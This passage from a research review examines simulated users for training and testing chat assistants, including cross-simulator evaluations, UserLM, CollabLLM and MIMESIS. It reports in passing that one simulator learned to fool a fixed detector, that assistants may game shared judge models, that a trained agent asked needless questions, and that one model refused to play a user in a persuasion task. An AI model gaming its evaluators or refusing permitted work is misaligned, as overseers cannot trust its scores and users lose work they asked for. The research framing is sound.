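Suh and colleagues also paired every assistant with every simulator. They added a second learned simulator that no assistant had trained with, built from later WildChat conversations with different chatbots. The table gives the judges' average scores. Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulators lead to higher scores than others.

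| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with role-play, real openings | Trained with role-play, real openings and personas | Trained with learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, real openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
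| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The same untrained assistant scored 7.6 points higher with the plain role-play simulator than with the learned one. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of inflated result an "easy mode".

The assistant trained with the learned simulator has the highest score in every row, including the four with simulators it was not trained with. When tested with plain role-play, however, the four trained assistants are only 1.1 points apart, so a developer would have no reason to prefer any of them. With the first learned simulator, they are 9.6 points apart. Schatzmann and colleagues similarly found in 2005 that all their systems scored about equally with the simplest user model. A cross-simulator test is informative only if the test simulator is demanding in ways the training simulator was not.

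In the restaurant study, the hand-written simulators were a harder test than the learned ones. The system trained with the learned simulator that used template sentences succeeded in 99.0% of dialogues with that simulator, but in only 30.5% with the hand-written simulator that used templates. Developers can't tell in advance which simulator will expose a fault, so it is safer to use several different kinds.

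Suh and colleagues suggest the cross-simulator test as a practical substitute for trials with people. It seems to rank assistants well, but their results show that it can greatly exaggerate an improvement. The assistant trained with plain role-play beat the untrained one by 12 points even when the learned simulator played the user, and by almost as much with the second learned simulator, but people saw no difference between the two assistants.

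Part of the reason may be that the participants did only writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered everything in WildChat. The judges are another likely cause, because the test changed the user but used the same judge models as training. An assistant that had learned what those judges score highly would still have benefited. On a benchmark with different judges, the trained assistant's advantage over the untrained one was small. A cross-simulator test should therefore change the judge as well as the simulator.

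A change of simulator can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making the simulator used in the test seem better for training than it is. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with either GPT-4o or the cheaper Qwen3-32B as the simulated user, and tested both groups with GPT-4o. The agents trained with GPT-4o generally did better. GPT-4o may be a better simulator, but only those agents had already practised with the simulator used in the test, which Qian and colleagues think probably helped.

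### Real openings, personas and larger simulators

WildBench, the benchmark with different judges, is a set of 1,024 difficult real conversations. The assistant gets a conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three new judge models assess the reply against a checklist of about 11 questions written for that conversation, such as whether the reply acknowledges something the user disliked. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply satisfies more of the checklist than the other assistant's.

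| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| The same, on a newer 32-billion-parameter model | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Learned, 14 billion parameters | 61.5% | 68.4% |
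| Learned, 32 billion parameters | 64.8% | 75.0% |

Real opening messages helped more than personas did. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas won only 51.0% of the time against the one trained with real openings alone, which is within the margin of error. A real opening is text that a person wrote, whereas a persona is another instruction for the same model to interpret. But the simulator had only a handful of personas, so a larger and more varied set might do better.

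When both simulators started from real openings, the assistant trained with the learned simulator won 60.0% of the time against the assistant trained with the role-play simulator. This fair comparison, which the human study lacks, suggests that real openings account for only part of the learned simulator's advantage.

A larger model improved the learned simulator but made little difference to the role-play simulator. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter learned simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion version 56.8% of the time. When the role-play simulator moved to a newer and larger model, the resulting assistant beat its predecessor 52.3% of the time, which is within the margin of error. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model only role-plays more fluently, while a larger model trained on real messages can capture more of how people write. The evidence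 for this is weak, because going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no clear difference to the learned simulator. All these models are also small by current standards, but Zhou and colleagues tested much stronger ones and found that general ability doesn't reliably make a model better at playing a user.

The order of the four main simulators stayed the same when Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an assistant half the size.

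### Longer conversations and open-ended tasks

An assistant trained with unrealistic users may make mistakes that add up over a conversation. Suh and colleagues checked this with a turn-by-turn comparison of the assistant trained with the learned simulator and the one trained with role-play and real openings.

When the role-play simulator played the user, the difference between the two assistants stayed about the same across turns, because the simulator's replies were orderly and cooperative and later turns were no harder than earlier ones. When the learned simulator played the user, both assistants did worse in later turns, but the one trained with role-play declined faster. In the human study, the assistant trained with the learned simulator also tended to win more often in later turns, but there were so few choices per turn that this could be chance.

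The benefit of the learned simulator also depended on the kind of task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with it satisfied more checklist items than the one trained with plain role-play, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding, where tasks tend to have a correct answer and success depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem. Someone who wants help with a short story may change their mind halfway through or dislike a draft without being able to say why, and an assistant needs practice with users who do this.

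This pattern fits the circularity argument. An unrealistic partner did little harm in tasks like chess, where the right answer doesn't depend on the user's reaction, and the most harm in tasks where it does.

### Training on records without a simulator

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without any simulated user. They took a real WildChat conversation and stopped it after one of the user's messages. The assistant wrote the next reply, and the judges scored only that reply.

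On WildBench, this assistant did better than every assistant trained with a role-play simulator and about as well as the one trained with the learned simulator (61.0% of checklist items, compared with 61.5%). What people had written seems to have mattered more than practising whole conversations.

WildBench favours this method, however, because it also tests a single reply to a real conversation, so it can't measure the benefit of asking a good question early on. In full conversations with the five simulators, the assistant trained with the learned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. Practice in conversation may well help, but it didn't help much in this experiment, and people never compared these two assistants.

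### Role-play practice that did help people

In *CollabLLM*, role-play simulators produced an assistant that people clearly preferred. It trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. What sets the method apart is the reward. To score a reply, it lets the conversation run on for a few turns with the simulated user and then judges the result, so that a reply earns credit for what it leads to. The score of such a conversation is roughly

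*R* = *S* − min(*λT*, 1) + *J*,

where *S* measures success at the task, *T* is the amount of text in the conversation, *λ* sets the penalty for length, and *J* is a judge model's rating of how engaging the assistant is, from 0 to 1. The reward for a reply is the average of *R* over several possible continuations.

In one case, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant writes one immediately, but the program also removes common words and punctuation, which the user didn't want. The trained assistant first asks about details such as which tool should split the text and how the program should handle errors. A judge that sees only the first reply prefers the program because it looks more complete, but one that sees the next two or three turns prefers the question because it leads to the right program.

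In the human study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the untrained model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained model. They talked with it for at least eight turns and rated it from 1 to 10 every three turns and at the end. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the untrained one, and people finished 10.4% faster. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained one.

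The instructed assistant asked questions, but one participant complained that it kept repeating them, and people took longer with it than with either of the others. They spent 15.6% less time with the trained assistant than with the instructed one. The underlying model could already ask questions, and practice with a simulated user apparently made it better at choosing when to ask them. This supports the reply that practice can help an agent act on what it already knows.

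The agent also learned to ask some unnecessary questions. Some participants said it asked for information they had already given. After training on programming tasks, in a test with questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%.

Qian and colleagues report that their agents did better with people than with simulated users. They trained the agents on five kinds of task, including travel booking, persuasion and puzzles, with a language model as the user and fixed rules for awarding points. They then had people play two guessing games with the trained agents. In one, the agent has to work out what the user is thinking of. Both agents scored 78% with people. With GPT-4o as the user, the smaller agent scored 61% and the larger one 56%. The test set has only 41 games,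 so these gaps are about seven and nine games.

The logs showed that this happened because GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints, for example that an event was in the past but not very long ago. Here the simulated user was less helpful than people, although simulated users were more helpful than people in most of the customer-service comparisons.

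This result is encouraging because the agents could use help that their practice partners had seldom given. The comparison includes only trained agents, though, so it isn't evidence that practice made them better with people. An untrained agent might have benefited just as much from the hints.

### Why the results differ

The two writing studies disagree about whether a plain role-play simulator is useful, and the task can't explain why. Suh and colleagues copied the three kinds of document from *CollabLLM*, along with the instructions for the simulator, so the simulators were nearly the same too.

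The reward is the most likely explanation. Suh and colleagues rewarded answers that fit the user's intent and were useful and clear. *CollabLLM* also rewarded engagement and penalised long conversations, both of which matter directly to someone who wants to finish a document. In the writing task, it measured success by comparing the final draft with a real article from the website Medium. This comparison used some human writing, but an article contains little information about how its author would have wanted an assistant to behave.

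The way people judged the assistants may also have mattered. In the study by Suh and colleagues, participants chose between two replies at every turn. If one assistant asks a sensible question and the other delivers a draft, many people will pick the draft. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply, so if one assistant asked a good question early on, the other could use the answer too. In *CollabLLM*, each person worked with a single assistant from start to finish, so its early questions had time to improve its later replies, and no other assistant benefited from the answers.

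Five turns may also have been too few. In *CollabLLM*, ratings of the untrained assistant fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the trained one rose.

The assistant in *CollabLLM* was also more than twice as large, and its simulated user ran on a different model. Both studies used an untrained model as the baseline, but one baseline may have left more room for improvement than the other. Participants complained that Llama-3.1-8B just agreed with them, which suggests it was unusually passive. If so, even crude practice in asking questions could have made a noticeable difference.

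These explanations are compatible, and no experiment has separated them. One way to do so would be to train assistants with each combination of reward and simulator, then have people complete whole conversations with each assistant. For now, it seems likely that role-play practice can teach an assistant a habit that the reward favors, such as checking what the user wants, but is less useful for teaching things that only a realistic reaction would reveal. *CollabLLM* included no learned simulator, so its success doesn't show that role-play is as good as practice with one.

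### Preferences and norms

These studies all measured whether people liked an assistant or got what they wanted from it, not whether it followed their norms. A participant may prefer a reply because it is longer or has better headings, and an assistant can be useful but tactless.

Writing tasks also involve few of the norms the circularity argument is about. The user starts the conversation, expects a reply to every message, and is the only person there. The assistant never has to decide whether to interrupt, what a silence means, or whether a remark would embarrass someone in front of colleagues. Both writing studies trained only small assistants, and Suh and colleagues worked only in English.

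Suh and colleagues came closest to testing norms with a group of WildBench items about neutrality and cultural sensitivity. Some of these check whether a reply stays polite while dealing with a user's confusion. The assistant trained with the learned simulator made some of its largest gains on these items, while one trained with role-play improved significantly only in clarity. Both were trained with the same rubric, which doesn't mention politeness or sensitivity, so the difference must have come from the simulated users. The result is limited evidence that an agent can pick up manners from realistic reactions alone, because language models did the checking and many of the items are about giving a balanced analysis, which has little to do with manners.

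None of these studies tests whether training makes agents better at following unwritten norms with people. Human raters in *SOTOPIA-π* judged whether a trained agent broke social rules, but only by reading its conversations with another model.

These studies neither refute nor directly support the strong version of the circularity argument. The assistant in *CollabLLM* pleased people by being engaging and asking questions, but it had been rewarded for engagement, so it didn't pick this up from its partner as an unwritten norm. The learned simulator in the study by Suh and colleagues drew on records of human reactions, so its success doesn't show that models can teach other models without human data. Plain role-play brought no benefit that people noticed, but nobody asked them about tact.

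## Simulators trained on records of human conversation

An interaction log can break the circle because people wrote half of it. The log is the external signal *S* in the earlier formula for an information-open loop. A simulator trained on the log learns something about how people behave and passes part of it on to the agent through its reactions. For example, if users tend to change the subject when a chatbot lectures them, the simulator can learn to do the same, even if no developer has noticed the pattern.

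Training on logs can also help when a model has learned how users behave but doesn't reproduce that behavior, because it changes what the model does by default. It doesn't correct a judge model that overlooks the user's reactions.

### Swapping the roles

*Flipping the Dialogue* introduced UserLM in October 2025, a simulator that learns to write the user's next message in a conversation rather than the assistant's next answer. A conversation with three user messages gives four training examples, because the model also learns to produce an end-of-conversation marker after the assistant's last answer. The researchers trained versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 343,951 conversations from WildChat. They put all of each user's conversations in either the training set or the test set, so the tests measure how well UserLM imitates people it hasn't seen.

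Each example also includes the user's intent, which GPT-4o summarised from the real conversation. Developers need the intent to direct the simulator to a particular task, but if it listed every detail, the simulator would only copy it out. The summaries are therefore brief and leave the details to the simulator.

They first measured how well UserLM predicts what real users wrote, using

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p<sub>i</sub>*),

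where *N* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to token *i*. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, UserLM-8B had a perplexity of 7.4, while an assistant model of the same size from the same family had 36.3.

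Six further tests looked at particular habits.

| Test | GPT-4o, role-play | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words copied from the intent | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (100 = perfect) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Looks human-written to an AI detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
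| Keeping to the original request | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

In the fifth test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually gave an answer even though it had asked the question. In the last test, the assistant can't answer a question about a song and suggests exploring unusual instruments instead. These two tests have no human figures, and some people would no doubt guess or accept the suggestion, so a score near 100% is not necessarily realistic.

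The researchers then had GPT-4o solve 65 mathematics and programming tasks for different simulated users. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% of the time when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower figure more realistic, though they did not run the tasks with human users. UserLM-8B also left out about a quarter of the required information and often added demands, such as a new name for a function, so it may have caused some of the failures.

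The abstract also states that "better assistants yield worse simulators". The results table supports a weaker claim, that general ability made no clear difference. In both pairs of assistant models, the larger one did better on three of the six tests and worse on the other three. Stronger evidence for the abstract's claim is that UserLM did worse when the researchers started its training from an 8-billion-parameter assistant than from a 1-billion-parameter one. When they started from base models, the larger version did better on all six tests. Size seems to help a simulator once it has human messages to learn from.

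### Sounding natural and staying on task

UserLM-8B often drifts off task or ends the conversation before it has conveyed its request. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one side of a trade-off. Role-play simulators convey the whole request but don't sound like users, while learned simulators sound more like users but drift from the request.

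Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, starts with the same role swap and then practises whole conversations with an assistant. The reward for a conversation is

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulator repeats itself word for word, copies its instructions or takes on the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's sub-goals that the simulator conveys, as assessed by a judge model. Naturalness is 1 if a detector classifies the simulator's messages as real. Termination adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after conveying every sub-goal and subtracts 0.2 if it ends too soon. A conversation that has a quality of 1, conveys four of five sub-goals, is classified as real and ends too soon scores 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6.

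The detector is a small model that learns to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. When Gul and colleagues trained it only once, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns. They therefore retrained it every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. Retraining the detector is consistent with the advice to hold the reference fixed, because the reference is the collection of real conversations, which stays the same.

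They also tried rewarding the simulator for naturalness as judged by a language model. Without any reward for naturalness, 42.0% of the simulator's conversations passed as human. This fell to 14.0% when the judge model scored naturalness from 1 to 5, and to 24.5% when it compared each conversation with a real one. With the retrained detector, 71.8% passed. This bears directly on the circularity argument, because training on a model's judgement of naturalness made the simulator less human than not training for naturalness.

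The table compares simulators on 2,000 test intents. A conversation counts as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the request, passes as human, ends properly and avoids the basic errors.

| User | Share of request conveyed | Passes as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, role-play | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 before practice | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
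| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

The pass rate is generous because a conversation passes if it fools any one of three detectors. Practice raised UserLM-2.0's average score with a commercial detector from 50.7 to 59.2, but lowered it from 50.7 to 36.1 with a detector trained on many simulators, and from 25.3 to 9.4 with one trained to recognise this specific simulator. Real users scored 96.4 with the last detector. Practice made UserLM-2.0 much better at staying on task, but it also made its conversations easier for detectors trained on simulators to recognise.

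UserLM-2.0's pacing is closer to that of real users. Real users repeated 38.8% of their sub-goals, and 33.3% of their messages only repeated earlier information. The figures for UserLM-2.0 are 39.0% and 33.0%, compared with 52.4% and 45.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real users also conveyed about 56% of their request in the first message, while the two role-play simulators in that comparison conveyed 70% to 77%. UserLM-2.0 is still wordier than real users, with a median of 59 words per sub-goal compared with 34.

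### What users think but don't write

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *HumanLM* that simulators trained to imitate responses can learn a user's fondness for emojis and still get the user's opinion backwards. Their own simulator first generates a user's likely state, such as a belief, an emotion or a stance, and then a response that fits it. In training, a judge model compares the state with the real user's response, so the simulator is rewarded for predicting that someone would disapprove, whatever words the person chose.

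In a test of HumanLM, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated replies for similarity to their own. HumanLM's reply was the most similar for 41.4% of them, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model and 27.9% for a model rewarded only for its final response. This is one of the few tests in which people judged a simulator of themselves. But HumanLM's advantage is modest, and a single reply to a post is little evidence of how HumanLM would behave over a whole conversation.

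The states in HumanLM are a model's guesses. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with an AI model about tasks of their own choosing and privately note why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. One participant's request for help with a trip looked routine, but the notes revealed an anxious, inexperienced traveller. This participant found the reply too generic and thought it had ignored the conference they were going to, but their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown.

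The collection contains 10,174 such notes. When three frontier models inferred the participants' reactions from the conversation, including the next message where there was one, a judge model rated the similarity to the real notes at 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5. They did slightly better on reasons, at 2.93. The notes also revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with only 450 in the messages from the same conversations. A simulator trained on messages alone would have no direct evidence of more than half of these cases.

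The notes are also an imperfect record. People can report only thoughts they are aware of, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that having to write down a reaction may sharpen it or even produce it.

### How MIMESIS was built

At Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) combined these methods in *MIMESIS*. They trained their simulator in three stages and published it in October 2026 in two sizes, with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

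In the first stage, the model learned to predict people's next messages from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections. On one test task, the original 9-billion-parameter model wrote a median of 540 words of reasoning before answering and scored 60.7. After training on messages, it wrote 56 words and scored 25.7. The logs contain no reasoning, so the model had apparently learned to answer without it. Further practice without reports of users' thoughts raised the score only to 36.0 and reduced the reasoning to a single word.

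The second stage used the notes collected by Jin and colleagues. The simulator learned to write a private thought and then the user's message, and the agent could see only the message. The finished simulator wrote a median of 583 words of reasoning on the same task and scored 63.0.

In the third stage, Phan and colleagues used rewards to train the simulator on 24 tasks. Most of the tasks came from *OdysSim* (2026), an earlier project that trained a separate expert simulator for each task and then combined them. Phan and colleagues instead trained a single simulator on all the tasks at once, and added a task of their own in which it plays a difficult customer.

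To decide what makes customers difficult, they had GPT-5.6 search the 2,155 conversations from *ThoughtTrace* for uncooperative behaviour. It started from a list of 16 kinds and merged what it found into 13. The most common by far was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements after the assistant had made progress, not answering its questions, and insisting on something after learning it was impossible.

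The simulator then acted out one of these behaviours with a customer-service agent for up to eight turns. A third of the scenarios called for no particular behaviour. The reward was

(2.0*e* + 1.5*p* + 1.0*n* + 0.5*c*) / 5,

where *e* scores whether the behaviour appeared, *p* whether it came at a suitable moment, *n* whether it seemed natural, and *c* whether the customer kept to the facts of the case. The evaluator halved the reward if the simulator announced the behaviour instead of showing it, for example by writing that it would now act as a frustrated customer. The 9-billion-parameter version did this in 41% of its first practice conversations, but almost stopped within 50 steps. In scenarios without an assigned behaviour, it remained cooperative.

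People supplied the messages and thoughts, but a language model compiled the list of behaviours, and GPT-5.5 was the judge in the third stage. If GPT-5.5 misjudges when a customer would lose patience, the simulator may have learned the same error despite the human data. Gul and colleagues got poor results with model judges, which makes this a real concern.

### How closely MIMESIS resembles people

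On a benchmark of 600 real chatbot conversations, MIMESIS-9B matched the real user's behaviour 94.0% of the time, averaged over five aspects. Claude Opus 5, the best of the other simulators, matched it 80.6% of the time. MIMESIS-9B's lead was largest in how users reveal information (91.3%, compared with 69.5%) and in the pace of the conversation (91.2%, compared with 72.5%). But on another benchmark, a judge model could tell its conversations from human ones about 89% of the time, compared with 92% for Claude Opus 5.

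In one PRISM conversation, a chatbot told someone learning English that it had added missing commas, although it hadn't. The learner thanked it and kept chatting. MIMESIS, playing the same person, also thanked it, while the three frontier models pointed out the mistakes. Huang found that GPT-6 Luna also tends to correct errors.

MIMESIS can also exaggerate a trait. In one shopping task, the customer was a private person who wanted a cheaper desk lamp. The human participant only wanted to know why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then gave both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave them immediately. The smaller MIMESIS model hesitated and then cooperated, but the larger one refused throughout and asked for a transfer.

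That task comes from τ-bench. Phan and colleagues report that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded there with 63.6% of real users, but with 82.4% to 84.4% when frontier models played the users. With the purpose-built simulators, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with real users. On a version of the User-Sim Index without the questionnaire, MIMESIS-9B scored 80.2, about the same as Osim-8B, the simulator from *OdysSim* (80.4), and higher than GPT-5.5 (76.7). People scored 91.8. MIMESIS did particularly well on reactions to the agent's errors, scoring 92.5, compared with 93.5 for people and 60.5 for Claude Opus 5.

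The comparison of success rates may be misleading, though. The 63.6% figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues reported for human customers talking to an agent running on the older GPT-5.2. Phan and colleagues describe no new trial with people on these tasks, and their other human figures also match the earlier study's. If they reused the success rate too, part of the gap of about 20 points reflects a better agent rather than easier users. A simulator that made the tasks too hard would then look more accurate than it is. Frontier models probably do make the tasks too easy, since Zhou and colleagues found this when the same agent served both human and simulated customers, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

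### Agents trained with MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues then froze the simulator and used it to train an agent with 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained an identical agent with GPT-5.5 as the user. The agents practised five kinds of task, including travel planning, customer service and persuasion, and were tested on those five and three new ones. Five other frontier models and four other purpose-built simulators played the user in the test.

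| Agent | Average score across nine simulated users | Average rank among five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with GPT-5.5 | 26.10 | 3.42 |
| Trained with MIMESIS-9B | 29.54 | 2.15 |
| Trained with MIMESIS-9B and coaching | 31.09 | 1.75 |

With each of the nine users, the agent trained with MIMESIS outscored the one trained with GPT-5.5, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. This is a fairly demanding cross-simulator test because no agent had practised with any of the nine.

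Coaching makes use of the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, another model reads the thought and the user's next message and writes a short note on how the agent could have answered better. A copy of the agent then rereads the original answer with the note in its context. If a token had probability *p* without the note and *q* with it, the token's weight in the additional training is

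*σ*(5(log *q* − log *p*)),

where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A token that the note makes twice as likely gets a weight of about 0.97. A token the note doesn't affect gets 0.5, and one it makes half as likely gets 0.03. The agent thus learns which parts of its answer to keep, although it never sees a note when it talks to users. Coaching also raised rewards in training when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Kimi-K3 played the user, so its benefit doesn't depend on a simulator that learned from human thoughts.

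Results were uneven on the persuasion task, where success depends most directly on the user's reaction. The coached agent's score rose from 57.5 before any training to 68.7 with GPT-5.6 as the user, but fell from 54.8 to 28.2 with Claude Sonnet 5. The agent may have learned a style of argument that works on some models and backfires with others, and nobody knows which of them people resemble. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in this task, so every agent scored zero with it.

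All nine testers were language models, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the improvement carries over to people. Their results show that training a simulator on human data can produce an agent that copes better with unfamiliar models, but people may notice no benefit from such a gain, as Suh and colleagues found. However, the assistant that people did prefer in Suh and colleagues' study had trained with a learned simulator, so MIMESIS might help too.

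### Why a low-scoring simulator might teach well

UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, lower than many role-play simulators. Yet Suh and colleagues trained their better assistant with a simulator built in much the same way. Their simulator was larger, but Gul and colleagues tested the two side by side and found them about equally poor, with 13.0% valid conversations for UserLM-8B and 14.1% for the larger simulator.

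The length of the request is a more likely explanation. With one sub-goal, 50% of UserLM-8B's conversations and 56% of the larger simulator's were valid. With six sub-goals, both figures fell to about 1%. Customers in τ-bench have long instructions full of names, order numbers and conditions, so the index tests these simulators on the kind of request they handle worst. Suh and colleagues instead started each practice conversation with a real user's first message, which typically contains more than half of the request. The simulator then only had to react, as it had learned to do from the logs.

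Some of the simulator's faults may also have little effect on training. If the simulator drops a requirement in all five conversations of a group, their scores all fall and the comparison between them hardly changes. Only faults that favour one way of answering over another teach the agent something wrong. The index also counts harmless differences between the simulator and people. This could explain why MIMESIS produced a better agent than GPT-5.5, at least with simulated testers, despite scoring lower for communication style.

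None of these studies trained an agent with UserLM-8B and then tested it with people, so the puzzle remains unsolved. Even so, a developer who chose a training partner by its score on the index might choose badly. Comparing the agents trained with different simulators would be safer.

### What the logs leave out

WildChat records how people talk to a chatbot. They don't greet it, apologise for being late or worry about embarrassing it in front of others, so a simulator can't learn from these conversations how people treat one another. UserLM-8B had lower perplexity on conversations than any of the general-purpose models *OdysSim* compared it with. But its perplexity was 12.9 on text in which people evaluate things, compared with about 7 for two models half its size whose further training was more general.

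Wu and colleagues' data included messages between people, from Reddit discussions about family conflicts and emails from the energy company Enron. But a judge model gave their simulator an average of 6.7 out of 100 for how well its replies to emails matched the employees' own. An office email often depends on a phone call or an old quarrel that the archive doesn't contain. A simulator trained on human correspondence can also fail at other tasks. The version of HumanLM trained on Reddit opinions produced almost no valid chatbot conversations when Gul and colleagues tested it.

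Departures are another weakness of these simulators. Some people leave because they have what they need and others because they have given up, but the records don't distinguish the two, so UserLM learns the same end-of-conversation marker for both. Gul and colleagues removed every conversation with only one user message, so their data excludes anyone who left after a single bad answer. Their reward also penalises the simulator for leaving before it has conveyed the whole request. This is sensible for testing whether an assistant can solve a task, but an agent that trains with such a user will rarely get feedback that it has driven someone away.

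The logs also come from particular people at a particular time. *Flipping the Dialogue* used only English conversations, and Jin and colleagues recruited online workers, most of whom were young, educated and frequent users of AI. The Enron emails date from around 2000. A simulator trained on any of these would be a poor guide to how a team in Nairobi or Osaka expects an agent to behave today. It may also fail to reproduce rare reactions even when the logs include them, as happened with the behavioural clones of Hanabi players.

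Better records would raise questions of consent. Jin and colleagues told participants what they were collecting and let them withdraw. Wu and colleagues obtained consent from the 111 people in their own experiment, but for the public comments, reviews and emails they relied on removing identifying details. Gul and colleagues warn that a simulator trained on real messages might reproduce private information. People would probably be least willing to share the conversations that would teach an agent most about unwritten norms, such as a team's private chat.

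Finally, a log contains reactions only to the assistants in use when it was collected. As the agent trains, it starts to do things those assistants never did, and the simulator has no human example to follow. For instance, ordinary chatbots speak only when a user writes to them, so WildChat contains no reactions to an agent that interrupts. A learned simulator would still produce a reaction, but it would have to draw on what the underlying model has learned about people in general, which is the original source of the circularity. Gul and colleagues trained and tested UserLM-2.0 with only one assistant and recommend using a wider range. That would help with differences between existing assistants, but to cover new kinds of behaviour, developers would have to let some people use the agent and add their reactions to the log.

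## Making simulated partners less compliant and more varied

Developers who have no suitable records can still change a role-play simulator's behavior by giving it a persona, examples or rules about when to cooperate. This is much cheaper than collecting human conversations. But these additions can teach an agent something new about people only if they contain information about real people. Otherwise, the simulator produces more characters that are all based on the model's existing idea of a difficult person.

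### Four kinds of difficult user

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built a simulator that can be difficult in four ways while it books a trip or returns a purchase:

- It asks for something the agent can't do, such as reserving a window seat in a system without seat selection.
- It drifts into small talk, and complains if the agent ignores this.
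- It loses its temper when the agent reports a failure or takes too long. The probability of an outburst rises with each such event, and after the first one the user stays cynical.
- It writes incomplete messages, such as "Book train, 2", or sends them too early ("I want to res").

A separate model tracks what the user has told the agent, so that even a difficult user eventually provides every necessary detail and the agent can't fail for lack of information.

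Small talk did the most harm, making five agents' success rates on average 29% lower than with a cooperative user. Impatient users made all the agents apologise more, which used up their limited steps and could annoy the user further.

A small agent trained only on conversations with cooperative users succeeded 78.8% of the time, averaged over cooperative users and the four difficult kinds. Including difficult users in the training data raised this to 86.9%. More than half of the gain came from conversations with users who ask for the impossible, where success rose from 61.2% to 85.7%. However, the same simulators played the users in both training and testing.

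The four categories in this simulator come from marketing research and real chat logs, and its very short messages imitate real ones. The rest, including what an angry customer writes, comes from the researchers' rules and from language models. Nine people compared this simulator with one that had only written descriptions of the behaviours, and they found it more realistic about 70% of the time, but they didn't compare it with real customers.

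This user gets angry because of what the agent does, unlike a persona that is angry from the start, so the anger works as a sanction. But the researchers chose the norms it enforces, so an agent could learn to respond to small talk whether or not real customers want to chat with a booking system.

### Why written directives produce caricatures

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trace unrealistic simulation to two causes. A model given no instructions about style writes polished, formal prose whoever it is playing, and one instructed to be difficult tends to exaggerate. When told that it was "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset. A test that uses such instructions therefore varies with the model playing the user.

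Many tasks in τ-bench contain directives of this kind. When Zhu and colleagues removed them, the agent's average success rate on shopping tasks rose from 61.4% to 68.4% across six simulators. They conclude that the directives had made the tasks artificially hard. But the largest rise, from 60.5% to 77.2%, came with GPT-4o as the simulator, which hardly exaggerated, so removing the directives must have made the tasks easier in some other way too.

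Their fix is to describe real people, using 7,275 profiles they extracted from WildChat. Each profile has up to 15 commands and, where possible, examples from the user's own messages. One command is to show hesitation with "hmm" or "ahh", and an example is "hmm i think the older people", which indicates how strong the habit is. Commands alone could turn a user into a caricature, which fits Thornton's point that examples can teach what a stated rule leaves open.

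A judge model compared the simulated user with the real one in five respects across 600 real conversations. Profiles raised the share of matches from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. The average for the other four respects rose from 6.9% to 33.3%, so the simulator still failed to match the real user on these two times out of three. GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played both parts and judged the results, so errors it makes in every role could go unnoticed.

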